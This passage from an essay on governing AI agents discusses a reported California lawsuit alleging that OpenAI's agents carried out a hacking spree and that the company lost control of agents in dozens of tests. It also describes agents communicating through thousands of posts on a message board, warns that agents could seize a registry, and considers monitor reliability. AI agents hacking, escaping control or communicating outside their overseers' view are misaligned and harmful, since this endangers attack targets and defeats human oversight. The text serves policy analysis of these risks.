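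Foreseeability, which Hadfield and Koh identified as a limit on owners' liability, is central to the case. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the court agrees, a developer could be responsible for what its agents do even if it did not predict the particular attack.

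California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. It alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state says OpenAI then answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on these allegations. Fifteen states have also demanded more transparency from the company, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

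The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would depend heavily on what the court counted as a violation:

| If the court counted | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| 80 incidents | $400,000 |
| 700 attacking agents | $3.5 million |
| 1 million misled customers | $5 billion |

These totals are only illustrations. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to obey court orders to change its practices. Such orders could affect the company more than a small fine would.

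### What the rules cannot reach

Agents can interact without joining any market. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and made about 18,000 posts on a German message board to communicate during a task. They were not trading, so a market's deposits and circuit breakers would not have applied to them. People can also use open-weight models to run unregistered agents on their own computers. Requiring banks and large websites to check credentials would make it harder for these agents to do business, but they could still deal with anyone willing to ignore the rules.

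A developer's research agents may never need to enter a market either. They can work for months inside a laboratory, where the developer supplies their computing power and decides what to record. The EU AI Act generally does not cover research and testing before a system goes on the market, although it does cover tests in real-world conditions. Lawsuits such as California's usually come after the damage. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions, to control the models they are testing. Rules for buyers and sellers would not give outside evaluators the access they need to check those controls.

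Market rules also do little to prevent harm that breaks no rule. When the twenty hospital groups closed their purchasing and staffing teams, every agent gave honest advice and every board acted legally. Registration would have shown who owned the agents, but it would not have given any group a reason to keep its teams.

Regulators may come to depend on AI agents too, because people could not read the records of millions of transactions. They would need agents to look for fraud and decide which traders should lose their deposits. If a regulator rented these agents from the companies it regulates, a fault in one company's model could affect both the trading agents and the agents overseeing them. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could gain control of the central registry and use it against others. Spreading control among several bodies would reduce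 this danger, but could make it harder to stop trading quickly in an emergency.

A regulator could check its own agents by secretly adding known violations to the records. If the agents found 70 out of 100, they would probably be missing about 30% of violations of that kind. The regulator would also need people to investigate a random sample of transactions from start to finish, because they might find violations that nobody had thought to include in the test.
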